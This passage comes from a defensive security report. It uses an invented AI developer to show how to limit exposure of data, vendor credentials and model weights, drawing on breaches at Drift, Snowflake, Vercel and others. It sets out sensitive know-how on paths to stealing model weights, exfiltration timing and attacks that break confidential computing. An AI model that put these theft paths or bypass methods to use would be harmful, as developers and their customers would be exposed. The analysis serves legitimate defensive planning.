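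Encryption can make up for some of this uncertainty. Fireworks lets customers supply the key that encrypts their stored datasets and checkpoints. If a customer later revokes the key, the vendor can't read the encrypted files it still holds. Revoking the key doesn't protect copies already saved in readable form. An intruder who controls the vendor's systems before the key is revoked may also be able to make them decrypt the files, as Cl0p did with MOVEit.

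### How many secrets remain

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Fernhill has saved 10 million coding-agent records at an even rate over two years, and one record in 10,000 contains a secret. A vendor that can read them all has access to 1,000 secrets. If Fernhill removes everything older than 30 days from the shared store, 30/730 of the records remain, or about 411,000 records with about 41 secrets. Redaction that catches 95% of those secrets then leaves about 2.

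How much this helps depends on what the remaining secrets give access to. Suppose one in ten still works and gives access to something valuable, such as an internal tool.

| What the vendor can read | Records | Secrets | Chance that at least one is valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | Almost 100% |
| Everything, redacted | 10,000,000 | 50 | 99% |
| Last 30 days | 411,000 | 41 | 99% |
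| Last 30 days, redacted | 411,000 | 2 | 19% |
| A redacted sample from the last 30 days | 50,000 | 0.25 on average | 2.5% |

Deletion alone removes 96% of the secrets but hardly changes the attacker's chance of finding a useful one, and redaction alone does no better. The chance falls substantially only when Fernhill does both, and it falls further if the vendor can work with just a sample.

Even 2 secrets can be enough, because an attacker needs only one that opens an account containing more credentials. At Cursor, a small number of leaked credentials gave an attacker access to a collection of support emails, which contained others. A company that has reduced 1,000 secrets to 2 should still assume that one of them works.

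Deleting personal data helps more directly. If each of the 10 million records described a different driver, a 30-day limit would reduce the number of victims to 411,000, even if the attacker copied every remaining record. A loss like Uber's therefore shrinks steadily as the company deletes more, while one like Cursor's can stay almost as likely until very few secrets are left.

The example probably overstates the benefit of deletion, because the oldest secrets are the most likely to have stopped working already. But some old secrets still work. Cursor's traces were mostly from 2025, so some of the credentials that worked in October 2026 may have been at least nine months old. The example also assumes that the scanner misses secrets at random. A flaw like the one in LangSmith would let through every secret of one kind, so if half of the 41 appeared in streamed output, more than 20 would remain.

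### When the work needs real data

Researchers at an AI developer may object that these limits would spoil their work. Real users make odd requests and mistakes that nobody would think to invent, and a model trained only on tidy synthetic examples may handle them badly. Researchers also have to give this year's model and last year's the same test to tell whether the new one is better, so they can't delete the test after 30 days.

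The objection is right about how long the developer needs the data, but the vendor rarely needs it for as long. Fernhill can keep its full archive in its own systems for years and give the vendor access to a copy for each job. For a four-day training run, the vendor needs the data for four days, plus some time to fix failures. Fernhill would have to protect its own archive under either arrangement.

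A test set that must last for years is often small enough for people to check by hand. A person reading one example a minute could check 2,000 in about 33 hours, and would notice things that a scanner misses, such as a password spelled out in a sentence. Fernhill would do this once and could then use the same clean set with every vendor.

Training rarely depends on the actual secrets either. A coding model has to learn where a program puts its key, and it can learn that equally well from a fake key of the right length. Names are harder to replace. Using the same false name throughout preserves who said what to whom, but it can make an example less useful when the real name matters, as in a question about a public figure. Fernhill may reasonably decide to keep the real names in some of those examples.

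The objection is strongest when a vendor trains on new data every day, because the shared store then always holds the most recent records for an attacker to find. Fernhill can still shorten the window. With the invented numbers above, seven days of records would contain about 10 secrets before redaction and 0.5 on average after it. But if a job fails, the engineers may have to upload older data again, and some teams will find this happens too often for a seven-day window.

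## Restricting what a vendor's credentials can do

A vendor that stores none of a developer's data can still expose it if the vendor holds a credential for the account where the data is stored. Cursor's key at Fireworks was one example. The developer can't protect the credential while the vendor has it, but the developer often decides what the credential gives access to, where it works and for how long.

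The thefts through Drift, Salesloft's sales chat application, are the best available test of such restrictions because the attackers had stolen the same kind of token for hundreds of companies with different settings.

### The Drift thefts of August 2025

Companies put Drift's chat window on their websites and connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. They authorized each connection through OAuth, and Drift held the token. Forrester's *The Abyss Of The Salesloft-Salesforce Breach May Reach The Challenger Deep* traces the thefts to March 2025, when attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account. Information they found there helped them enter Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud, AWS, and take the tokens.

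From August 8 to 18, the attackers used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's investigators told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potential victims. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers then searched the data for more credentials, such as AWS keys, passwords and Snowflake tokens. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens.

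Cloudflare and Okta both used Drift with Salesforce, and the attackers had a token for each company. They took the text of Cloudflare's support cases but got nothing from Okta, because their requests came from a network address Okta had not approved.

Attackers can copy a vendor's credential and use it from their own machines, as the Drift attackers did. They can also send requests from inside the vendor's systems, which makes the requests look like the vendor's own. Several common restrictions stop only the first method.

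### Removing grants nobody needs

Revoking a grant altogether takes less work than any other restriction. An administrator checks whether any employee still needs each grant and revokes the ones nobody needs. This takes a few hours, and occasionally the administrator has to restore a grant because someone's tool has stopped working. Revocation stops both kinds of thief, since neither has a working credential afterward.

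In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, disclosed a breach that began with one such grant. An employee had used a work account to sign up for an AI tool that makes presentations and documents. The tool's maker, Context.ai, states that Vercel was not its customer, that the employee chose "Allow All", and that Vercel's own settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access. Attackers broke into Context.ai and probably took some of its users' OAuth tokens. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used this access to take over the employee's Google work account and then their Vercel account. From there the attacker reached internal systems and read some customers' environment variables.

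Context.ai detected the intrusion in March and shut the product down, but the tokens that thieves had already copied still worked at Google until somebody revoked them there. Context.ai told one customer about the intrusion that month but didn't connect it to Vercel until April. If Vercel's administrators had noticed the grant, they could have revoked it at any time without Context.ai's help.

They could also have required an administrator's approval before any new service got access. That approval has to be quick, because some employees will use a personal account rather than wait for their tools.

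Leaving a vendor doesn't revoke the credentials it held. Vercel warns its customers that even after they delete a project or their whole account, the secrets stored there still work at the companies that issued them.

### Narrowing the scope

If a vendor needs some access, the next step is to limit what its credential permits. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact the company. According to Cloudflare (2025), Drift's stolen credential let the attackers list the types of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce account and read the text of support cases, where some customers had pasted secrets. Cloudflare's staff searched the stolen text, found 104 of the company's own API tokens and replaced them all, though they saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

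A chat tool might need to look up a visitor's company and save a new contact, but it probably doesn't need old support correspondence. Cloudflare doesn't say which permissions it had given Drift, or whether Drift would have worked with fewer. It now advises organizations to give outside applications the least access they need and never to give a vendor an administrator's account. Drift worked through a user account in Salesforce, and an administrator could probably have stopped that account from reading cases. The attackers would still have got in and might have taken contact details, but they wouldn't have got the 104 tokens.

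Drift's connection to Google email had a tighter scope. The attackers also used tokens for this connection on August 9, but Larsen and colleagues found that the tokens could open only the mailboxes that someone had specifically connected to Drift, and no others at the same company.

The service that holds the data enforces a credential's scope, so a narrow scope limits both a thief inside the vendor and one who has copied the credential. Finding out which permissions a tool uses takes time. Fernhill, the invented developer, can connect a new tool to a test account with almost no permissions and add them one at a time until the tool works. Restricting existing tools is harder because a mistake could break one that sales staff use every day. Expert Insights reports that, in Verizon's 2026 data, it took nearly eight months to resolve half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions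 in cloud accounts.

Keys for AI models need the same treatment. Customers of the testing company Braintrust had stored their AI providers' keys with it. On May 4, 2026, Braintrust discovered that someone had entered one of its AWS accounts. The company confirmed harm to one customer in a notice quoted in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026). Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that every tool of this kind becomes a "credential warehouse", because one break-in can expose dozens of customers' accounts at AI providers.

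Fernhill can create a separate key for its testing tool. Where the AI provider allows it, the key would work only for the models under test and stop working after $500 of use in a month. Some victims of LLMjacking have seen charges of $100,000 a day. At that rate, a thief with an unlimited key would run up $1.6 million in 16 days. With the capped key, the loss would be $500, or $1,000 if the theft ran into a second month, but Fernhill's own tests would stop once the thief had used up the limit.

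A host can also restrict who reads a stored secret. Vercel lets customers mark an environment variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading its value later. The attacker in April decrypted only variables without this mark. The feature seems to have protected customers who had turned it on, and Vercel has since introduced stronger defaults. Customers who had not turned it on may have been affected quickly. Trend Micro cites one customer who said OpenAI warned it of a leaked API key on April 10, nine days before Vercel disclosed the breach. Nobody else has confirmed that account.

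### Requiring strong logins from vendor staff

Some vendors' employees log in to a customer's systems themselves, as the staff of Fernhill's labelling firm do. Fernhill can require each of them to use a named account and to sign in through Fernhill's own login page with a physical security key. If a key costs $50, equipping 40 people costs $2,000. Fernhill will probably spend more on the staff time needed to add and remove accounts as people join and leave the project.

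The 2024 Snowflake thefts show what happens without such rules. According to Mandiant's investigators, cited by Cybersecurity Dive, the victims' accounts had no MFA, the stolen passwords were still valid, and no rule limited the addresses from which people could log in. Requiring MFA, changing the passwords, or restricting those addresses would each have kept out someone who had only a stolen password.

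The passwords came from infostealers, malicious programs that copy the logins saved on a computer. CyberScoop reports that in several cases the infected machines belonged to contractors who also used them for personal activities such as gaming. A customer can't keep malware off a contractor's computer, but it can require MFA so that a stolen password alone isn't enough to log in.

Adding a strong login is not enough if the old one still works. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) notes that some Snowflake accounts were not connected to their company's central login system, and others had a direct login page that bypassed it. Fernhill should turn off password logins once the new login works, and look for leftover accounts belonging to people who have left.

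Strong logins would not have helped Cloudflare in August 2025, because Drift's tokens belonged to a program and nobody had to log in. Strong logins also don't stop a thief who copies the session token after a login, as happened to Okta's customers in 2023. An infostealer on a contractor's computer can copy session tokens too. Fernhill could guard against this by lending contractors its own laptops and blocking all other computers, but that may be worthwhile only for the few contractors who handle its most sensitive projects.

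### Limiting the network addresses

A network allowlist limits a credential to listed addresses. The service refuses requests from any other address, even if the credential is genuine.

In *The Salesloft incident* (2025), Okta calls the address rule the most important control in preventing a breach at the company. After hearing of the thefts, its staff checked their logs and found failed attempts to use a Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account. They compared the attempts with the technical details Google had published and concluded that the same attackers were responsible.

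The account of the blocked attempt comes from Okta, which sells products that restrict stolen tokens, and Google's report doesn't mention Okta. But the other evidence is consistent with Okta's account. The addresses on Google's list belong to rented servers at AWS and the cloud host DigitalOcean, and to Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Cloudflare logged successful logins from the same two rented servers. A rule that admitted only Drift's own addresses should have blocked every address on the list.

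A rule that limits which IP addresses can use a vendor's credentials has to be narrow. Drift's systems ran on AWS, so an administrator might have allowed every AWS address. That would have let in the AWS server that the attackers used for most of the Cloudflare intrusion.

An allowlist takes little work for a credential that a program uses. The administrator enters the IP addresses that the vendor publishes and must update them when they change, or the connection breaks. An allowlist takes more work for people, because they work from home and travel. Okta had every employee connect through a VPN with fixed addresses, which it describes as a significant effort.

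Other victims could apparently have done the same for Drift. Okta points out that Drift had published its addresses before the thefts and that Salesforce could restrict a connected application to them. In autumn 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another vendor whose product connects to Salesforce, and Okta says the same controls protected it again. This case is weaker evidence because Okta doesn't describe a blocked attempt.

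The Drift attackers also had little reason to work around Okta's rule when hundreds of other accounts were open to them. They had already been inside Drift's cloud systems and might have been able to send their requests from there. If most of Drift's customers had used allowlists, the attackers would have had much more reason to try that.

### Shortening a credential's life

A credential that expires soon is less useful to a thief. Mandiant found that many of the passwords used against Snowflake's customers had not changed for up to four years, according to iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments*. The Stack reports that one of them had been exposed since November 2020, so even a yearly change would have made it useless.

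OAuth access tokens can expire much sooner, typically after an hour or so. The program then uses a longer-lived refresh token to get a new one. The Drift attackers stole both kinds of token, so shortening only the access tokens' lifetime would not have kept them out for long if they could exchange the refresh tokens as Drift did.

After the breach, Cloudflare began weekly replacement of the secrets for every service connected to its Salesforce account. According to its timeline, the attackers first logged in late on August 12 and finished copying the cases on August 17, about 109 hours later. A weekly replacement, timed independently of the attack, would have had roughly a 65% chance of falling within that period. If the attackers couldn't get the new secret, they would then have lost access before they finished copying.

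But that estimate depends on the attackers being slow. They spent most of the 109 hours exploring, and the final copy took just over three minutes. An attacker who already knows how Salesforce works could finish before a one-hour token expires. Copying from 700 companies one at a time at that speed would take about 39 hours, but an attacker could copy from many at once.

How long a token should last depends partly on whether the service can revoke it or detect its theft. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), draft guidance for US government agencies, sets a basic lifetime for tokens and allows for adjustment where a service can do either.

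Keys that expire quickly need automatic renewal, since nobody will replace a key by hand every hour. If the renewal fails at night, the connection stops until an engineer fixes it. For a vendor that can't renew automatically, Fernhill might settle for replacing the key every month.

### Binding a token to a key

One way to build a sender-constrained token, which is useless without its owner's cryptographic key, is DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, which Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) set out as an internet standard. It works in four steps:

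1. The vendor's program creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key and can show the public key to anyone.
2. When the program asks for a token, it signs the request with the private key. The server that issues the token records in it which public key it belongs to.
3. With every later request, the program sends the token and a freshly signed proof. The proof covers the type of request, the web address it is going to, the time, a one-off ID and a fingerprint of the token.
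4. The service that holds the data checks that the signature matches the key recorded for the token, and that the proof is recent and fits this request. If not, it refuses.

A thief who has only the token can't produce the signature. Stealing an old proof too helps little, because each proof works for only one address and soon expires. The service can also require each proof to include a number it has just chosen, so a thief can't prepare proofs in advance.

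Mutual TLS does much the same thing for the whole connection. In an ordinary encrypted connection, only the service proves its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS, the program connecting to the service also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The token contains a fingerprint of the program's certificate, and the service accepts the token only over a connection that uses that certificate. Someone has to issue and renew the certificates, and equipment that decrypts traffic between the program and the service can stop this from working. DPoP avoids the certificates, but the program has to sign every request. Both methods require changes to the vendor's software and to the service it connects to.

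NIST, the US standards agency, writes that DPoP, which binds a token to a cryptographic key, can mitigate many kinds of token theft, whether software or a person uses the token. The Drift thefts don't show whether DPoP works, because Okta credits its IP address rule with protecting it. The case for binding tokens therefore rests on how the method works, and it has two weak points.

A token that works only with a private key can still be misused if the vendor stores both in the same folder, because a thief can take both and use them from anywhere. The vendor should keep the key in hardware that signs requests but never releases the key.

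DPoP binds refresh tokens to a key the program holds, but only for programs that have no credential of their own, such as a phone app. A vendor's server usually has its own password for requesting tokens, so its refresh token is not bound. A thief who steals both can request a new access token and bind it to the thief's own key. The vendor can prevent this by having its server identify itself with a key held in hardware instead of a password.

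### Approving each sensitive session

A vendor that needs powerful access only occasionally can be given it only when needed. Suppose an engineer at Fernhill's inference provider sometimes has to inspect the storage folder that holds the released model's weights. The engineer requests access and gives a reason. If a Fernhill employee approves the request, the system issues a credential that expires after two hours.

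If this happens three times a month, the access exists for about 6 of the month's 720 hours. A thief who copies the credential has at most two hours to use it. A thief inside the provider has to wait for the next approved session or request one while posing as the engineer. The false request is the bigger danger, because a busy employee may approve anything that looks routine. The approver should check that the request matches a fault Fernhill already knows about and, if it doesn't, call the engineer on a number already on file.

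Approval takes time on both sides, and it can delay an urgent overnight repair unless someone at Fernhill is on call. It also doesn't suit programs that run all day, because nobody could approve every lookup by Drift or every request from a customer support tool. Fernhill should require it only for weights, unreleased models, administrators' accounts and bulk exports, where requests are rare enough for someone to read them properly.

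### When the attacker is inside the vendor

Suppose Fernhill gives a vendor a credential for its customer database. Attackers break into the vendor, and Fernhill discovers the theft and cuts the vendor off after 16 days. The credential's only restriction is how long it lasts, which could be 90 days if it is a key or one hour if it is a token.

If the attackers copy the credential once and then lose access to the vendor, the 90-day key will probably still work for the full 16 days until Fernhill notices. If they steal it on a random day of its life, there is an 18% chance that it expires sooner, and they have 14.6 days of access on average. The token gives them an hour at most, unless they also got a refresh token and whatever they need to use it.

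One-hour tokens are no safer than a 90-day key if the attackers stay inside the vendor. Over sixteen days, the vendor's program will request about 384 tokens, and the attackers can use each one as it arrives. If the 90-day key expires, they can read its replacement.

| What the attackers do | Access with a 90-day key | Access with a one-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the credential once | Up to 16 days | Up to 1 hour |
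| Stay inside the vendor for all 16 days | 16 days | 16 days |
| Stay for 2 days, then leave with a copy | Up to 16 days | 2 days and up to 1 hour |

The last row is a middle case. Vendors often find and remove an intruder before they know what the intruder took, as Context.ai did. Short-lived tokens then limit the customer's exposure to the time the intruder was inside, even if the vendor takes weeks to warn anyone.

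An allowlist doesn't stop attackers who can send requests from the vendor's machines, because those machines have approved addresses. Binding credentials to a signing key doesn't stop them either. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that hostile code running inside a program can use the program's key, and they consider this threat beyond what DPoP can solve.

Limiting both the scope and the quantity of access helps. Suppose Fernhill's database has 200,000 customers, and the vendor's support agents look up about 300 of them on a normal day. If the database blocks lookups beyond 500 a day, attackers inside the vendor can take at most 8,000 records in 16 days, or 4% of the total. Without the limit, they could take everything in minutes. At Cloudflare, the attackers checked how many requests Salesforce would allow and then copied the cases with a bulk export, a function that a chat window probably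 never needs.

An allowlist and a bound token still help somewhat in this case, because they force attackers to stay in the vendor's systems. That is slower and riskier than taking 700 tokens and leaving, and it gives the vendor more chances to catch them. Okta similarly argues that these controls make attacks harder and give defenders time. The extra work may lead a group that wants quick money from many victims to choose other targets.

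### When a vendor doesn't support a restriction

Many services don't offer these controls. Okta wanted address limits on all the online services it uses but found that many providers don't offer them. It also made a short list of controls mandatory for its critical providers, but two years later, in November 2025, some still didn't comply. After the Fireworks breach, Cursor extended its network restrictions across its service providers only "where possible". Fernhill is a smaller customer than Okta, so it can expect less from its providers.

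An allowlist depends mainly on support from the service that holds the data. The vendor using the credential only has to send its requests from a few known addresses. Drift met both conditions before the thefts, but the attackers who targeted Cloudflare still logged in from a rented server. At least some of the damage in August 2025 came from customers not using a control they already had.

An organization can apply several restrictions without the vendor's help. Fernhill can revoke an old access grant, connect a tool through an account with access to less data, give each vendor its own key, and replace keys by hand. Snowflake's customers could have turned on MFA and restricted logins by IP address themselves. Pressure after a large breach can also change what a service requires. During the 2024 thefts, Snowflake's security chief, Brad Jones, announced that the company planned to require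 customers to use controls such as MFA or network rules.

If the service holding the data lacks a control, Fernhill can sometimes put its own program between the vendor and the service. The program keeps the real credential and gives the vendor a weaker one. It checks the address of each request, permits only certain types of request, counts the records and passes the request on. The vendor can't lose the real credential because it never has it. This works well for a simple task such as looking up one customer, but less well for a product designed to connect directly to Salesforce or Google.

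Fernhill's engineers would have to maintain the program, and it would hold credentials for many services in one place, as LiteLLM's gateway does. The program makes sense for two or three vendors with access to something that Fernhill couldn't replace. For a note-taking tool that requires access to every file in the company, it's simpler to refuse the grant and find another tool.

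## Keeping model weights safe on a cloud provider's machines

A developer that runs its models on another company's machines must put the complete weights on them, whereas it can refuse to connect a note-taking tool and can send a labelling firm only a small sample of its data. A model uses its weights to produce every word of an answer, so the machine must hold them in readable form for as long as it serves customers. Fernhill, the invented developer, can't redact the weights, replace them with made-up ones or delete them after 30 days.

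The American research organization RAND (2024) concluded that someone who steals a model's weights can misuse the model almost without restriction. The thief needs the model's design, which the weights may reveal, and computers to run it. Fernhill therefore has to limit who can reach the machines and how quickly data can leave them.

### Who secures what

A cloud provider secures its buildings, its servers and the hypervisor, which is the software that divides a physical server into virtual machines (VMs). Each VM behaves like a separate computer. The customer secures whatever runs inside its VMs, decides who can log in to its cloud account, and sets permissions on its storage. The provider's security doesn't protect a customer whose own passwords have leaked, as the Snowflake thefts showed.

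Some security flaws need repairs by both the cloud provider and the customer. In November 2026, Google Cloud warned that three flaws in AMD's Turin processors could leak data between programs in the same VM. According to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026), the fix required patching the operating system inside the VM and then stopping and restarting it, so a customer that left the repair entirely to Google could have stayed vulnerable.

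A thief could reach Fernhill's weights by five paths:

- **Fernhill's own cloud credentials.** An attacker who steals an engineer's session, or poisons a program that has a powerful role, can download the files. To the provider, this looks like a customer reading its own storage.
- **The provider's staff and support tools.** An attacker could bribe an employee or take over a support account, as happened at Okta.
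- **The provider's control systems.** These create and manage the VMs, and anyone who controls them can normally read a VM's memory. Sometimes another customer can get that far. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that researchers read 127 gigabytes of a DigitalOcean server's memory from inside a single VM.
- **A smaller hosting company.** A developer that runs short of machines may rent more from a company with fewer security staff and fewer controls to offer.
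- **Partners that serve the model.** Fernhill's outside inference provider has its own copy of the released model.

### Encrypting weights with Fernhill's own key

Cloud storage commonly encrypts each file with its own key, then encrypts that key with a master key held in a separate service. To open the file, a program must have the service decrypt the file's key. The customer can control the master key and decide which accounts may use it. Some providers also let customers keep the master key outside the provider's cloud.

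This stops a thief who gets only the stored files, perhaps from a backup or through a provider employee who can copy storage but can't use the key. Fernhill can also disable the key when it stops using a host, as it can with datasets stored at Fireworks.

The first path stays open, because an attacker with the right Fernhill credential can ask the service to unlock the file just as Fernhill's programs do. Someone who controls the hypervisor can also copy the weights from a server's memory once they are loaded. Keeping the master key elsewhere prevents neither attack, although it gives Fernhill its own record of every request to use the key.

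### Approving access by the provider's staff

A provider's engineers occasionally need to look at a customer's data to fix a fault. Google's Access Approval and Microsoft's Customer Lockbox let the customer approve or refuse this access, and the provider logs what its staff do. Both products have exceptions, including for some emergencies.

With this turned on, an attacker who takes over a support engineer's account would still need Fernhill's approval to open its files. That closes much of the second path if Fernhill checks each request properly. It works only if every support tool that can open the data requires that approval, and one is easy to miss, as Okta's overlooked Files tab shows.

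An attacker who controls the hypervisor doesn't need a support tool to steal the weights. An attacker using Fernhill's own credentials doesn't need one either, because that theft doesn't involve the provider's staff.

### Keeping the weights in a separate account

Fernhill can put its weights in a cloud account that contains nothing else, with its own administrators and no permissions carried over from other projects. The model gateway at the top of Fernhill's vendor ranking was dangerous only because an engineer had reused a role that could read the weights. A separate account would make that mistake much harder, because someone would have to deliberately grant access from one account to the other.

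A separate account is the cheapest of these measures for narrowing the first path, but the servers that run the model and some researchers must still be able to read the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A separate account also does not protect the weights from the provider, which runs the machines beneath all of Fernhill's accounts.

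### Limiting how fast data can leave

Model weights are unusual among valuable secrets because they are so big. A password takes up a few bytes, but a large model can take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. If a server can send data out at 1 gigabit per second, a thief can copy that model in about 2.2 hours. Limiting outbound traffic to 1 megabit per second would increase that time to about 93 days.

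But the thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that models still work decently with 4 bits per weight, a quarter of the 16 bits assumed here. Part of a model might also be useful on its own. RAND therefore suggests assuming that a thief needs to take at most a tenth of the model's full size.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
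| The full model | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| A version with 4 bits per weight | 250 GB | 33 minutes | 23 days |
| RAND's cautious assumption | 100 GB | 13 minutes | 9 days |

A thief who goes unnoticed for 16 days at the slower speed would get 173 gigabytes. That is about a sixth of the full file but more than enough under RAND's cautious assumption, so Fernhill would need a lower limit or faster detection. To get the smaller sizes, the thief has to run code next to the weights to shrink them. Someone who can only download from storage has to take the full file.

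The limit also has to let through enough data to serve customers. A 500-word answer takes up about 3 kilobytes, so 1 megabit per second can carry roughly 3.6 million answers a day, ignoring the extra data sent with each one. That is plenty for a small developer, but a service with hundreds of millions of users would need a much higher limit, and a thief could hide stolen weights in the larger flow of data.

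For researchers who run their own code on the weights, RAND suggests limiting total output to, for example, less than 1% of the weights' size per year, or 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. RAND also suggests a possible quota of 1 gigabyte a month per researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. For a model this size the two suggestions conflict, because 50 full quotas add up to 600 gigabytes a year. An attacker would have to control many accounts to exploit this, but Fernhill should still set one limit for the whole group.

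RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought they wouldn't work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. The arithmetic partly supports both sides. To defend against states, RAND suggests limiting all traffic from a protected site, perhaps to 5% of the weights' size per year. With a one-terabyte model, each site could then send only about 46,000 answers a day, at 500 words each.

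An outbound limit mainly slows an attacker who has broken into the model's servers through a stolen session or a poisoned package. It can fail to stop a thief who uses Fernhill's credentials to download directly from the storage service, because that traffic never passes through the limited servers. To prevent this, Fernhill has to set the storage service to reject requests from outside Fernhill's private network and block copies to other cloud accounts. It should also require two people to approve any change to these rules, because otherwise an attacker with one stolen administrator account could remove them. The provider's own control systems may be able to bypass all of these protections.

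### Encrypting weights while the model runs

Confidential computing is meant to protect data from the provider itself. Fernhill would use it in three steps:

1. The processor encrypts the VM's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has.
2. When the VM starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of its software and signs a report containing it. This is called attestation.
3. Fernhill checks the report and, if the software is what it expected, releases the key that decrypts the weights.

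Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the GPU issues its own report and the hardware encrypts the connections between the main processor and the GPUs. The weights stay protected in memory and as they move between chips.

In principle, this blocks attacks through the provider's staff and control systems, and makes a smaller host safer to use. It doesn't help if Fernhill's own approved software is malicious. If someone had installed the poisoned LiteLLM package in the VM before Fernhill approved the VM's software, the report would correctly show that the approved software was running, but that software would include the malware. RAND therefore asks that the protected code be able to send out only the model's answers.

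Researchers have recently broken this protection in several ways, and the access they needed matters a great deal for judging the risk from criminals.

Two attacks on AMD processors need no physical access to the server. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Skyfall requires control of the hypervisor. Researchers used it to recover a disk-encryption key from a test VM, but they had changed the VM to pause at the right moment. A real attacker would need another way to find that moment. Mior requires control of both the hypervisor and the BIOS (the built-in software that starts the server), plus a device such as a graphics card, which AI servers already have. It let the researchers read and change a protected VM's memory in all 1,000 attempts and produce a false attestation report. *Mior* (2026) describes the attack as software-only.

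A criminal group that took over a host's control systems might therefore be able to carry out either attack on a server without the fixes. AMD's fixes date from August 12, but the company planned to send server makers the firmware for Skyfall only in November and the firmware for Mior only in December. Fernhill can't install that firmware on rented servers, so it should ask its host when the host will install it.

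Other attacks need someone to touch the machine. DDRop uses a small circuit board, which costs under $200 to build, placed between the processor and its memory. The board discards some of the data that the processor tries to save, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the attacker also has to control the server's software. Researchers used DDRop to read a protected VM's private memory on Intel's system. A gang working from another country can't easily install the board at a guarded data center, but a bribed technician could. If the host is small, the developer may also know little about who enters its building.

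In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) also needed physical access, and their equipment cost less than $1,000. They extracted the key that an Intel server uses to authenticate its attestation reports. With it, they could forge reports for any machine, and they passed NVIDIA's check while running work on an unprotected GPU. An attacker therefore needs physical access only to their own server, not to Fernhill's.

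The attacker would still have to get Fernhill to send the weights to the wrong machine. A dishonest host could do that, and redirecting the connection may also work. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can do this silently after the customer has verified a genuine server. The check confirms which software is running but not where the server is. The team tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the redirection.

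Chuang and colleagues suggest either verifying that the server is in a secure cloud data center or accepting only named processors in known locations. Fernhill could do the second with a small host by listing the processors it rents. The chipmakers don't promise that their products will stop physical attacks, so Fernhill still has to trust whoever guards the building.

The GPU's protection also depends on the main processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2025 analysis of NVIDIA's system, explains that the protected VM holds all the sensitive data before it goes to the GPU and can configure the GPU. An attacker who breaks into that VM with Mior may not need to attack the GPU.

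Confidential computing is still useful despite these attacks. Someone who controls the hypervisor can read the weights on an ordinary VM without using any of these attacks, but with confidential computing and current firmware, they would need a new vulnerability or someone with physical access to the server.

### Smaller hosts and partners

A small host may not offer Fernhill all these controls, but Fernhill can still decide which model to put there. If it uses the host only to serve the released model, a theft won't expose its next model. It can also rent whole servers so that no other customer's VM runs on the same machine.

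A partner that serves the model is harder to restrict, because Fernhill's account rules and outbound limits don't apply to a copy in the partner's account. Fernhill depends on the partner to apply the same controls. Fernhill could instead run the model in an account it controls on the partner's cloud, with the partner only passing requests to it. But Fernhill would then have to operate the servers itself, which is much of the work it hired the partner to do.

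### What RAND and the developers ask for

RAND drew on interviews with about 30 experts to define five security levels. Level 2 is meant to stop professional criminals who look for easy targets, and level 3 is meant to stop crime syndicates and dishonest employees. Several of the rules in these levels concern vendors and hosts.

| Subject | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | On servers only, never on laptops | In a few centrally managed places, with several people approving each full copy |
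| Cloud hosting | A standard provider's data center is enough | A network reserved for sensitive data, on machines not shared with other organizations |
| Access | Physical security keys and a log of every sensitive action | Only through interfaces that make copying hard |
| Vendors | Security staff review every new vendor | Vendors that could reach sensitive material need security to match the developer's |

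Level 3 also forbids giving any third-party service access to the weights. It allows storage with a cloud provider, so RAND presumably doesn't mean to rule out renting machines. But the rule seems to exclude Fernhill's arrangement with its inference provider.

RAND first includes confidential computing at level 4, which is for defence against states. Its experts overwhelmingly supported it as a next step, but in 2024 they considered the GPU version too new for everyday use. Leaving it until level 4 is sensible for a developer worried mainly about criminals, because a stolen cloud credential is an easier way in than an attack on the hypervisor, and separate accounts and tight permissions deal with stolen credentials for less money. RAND based its levels on expert judgment, not tests against real thieves, and its experts disagreed about the details of level 3. A later RAND design, *Highly Secure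 Inference Data Centers*, concerns level 5, which is for defence against the most capable states.

Some developers have written similar requirements into their own safety frameworks. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to document how models that need its stricter security standard meet that standard, even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. When Anthropic first applied the standard in May 2025, it announced limits on outbound data from the systems that hold its weights. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework states its security recommendations in terms of RAND's security levels. These documents set goals for the developer, but an outsider can't learn from them what any particular host has to do.

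### Known losses of weights

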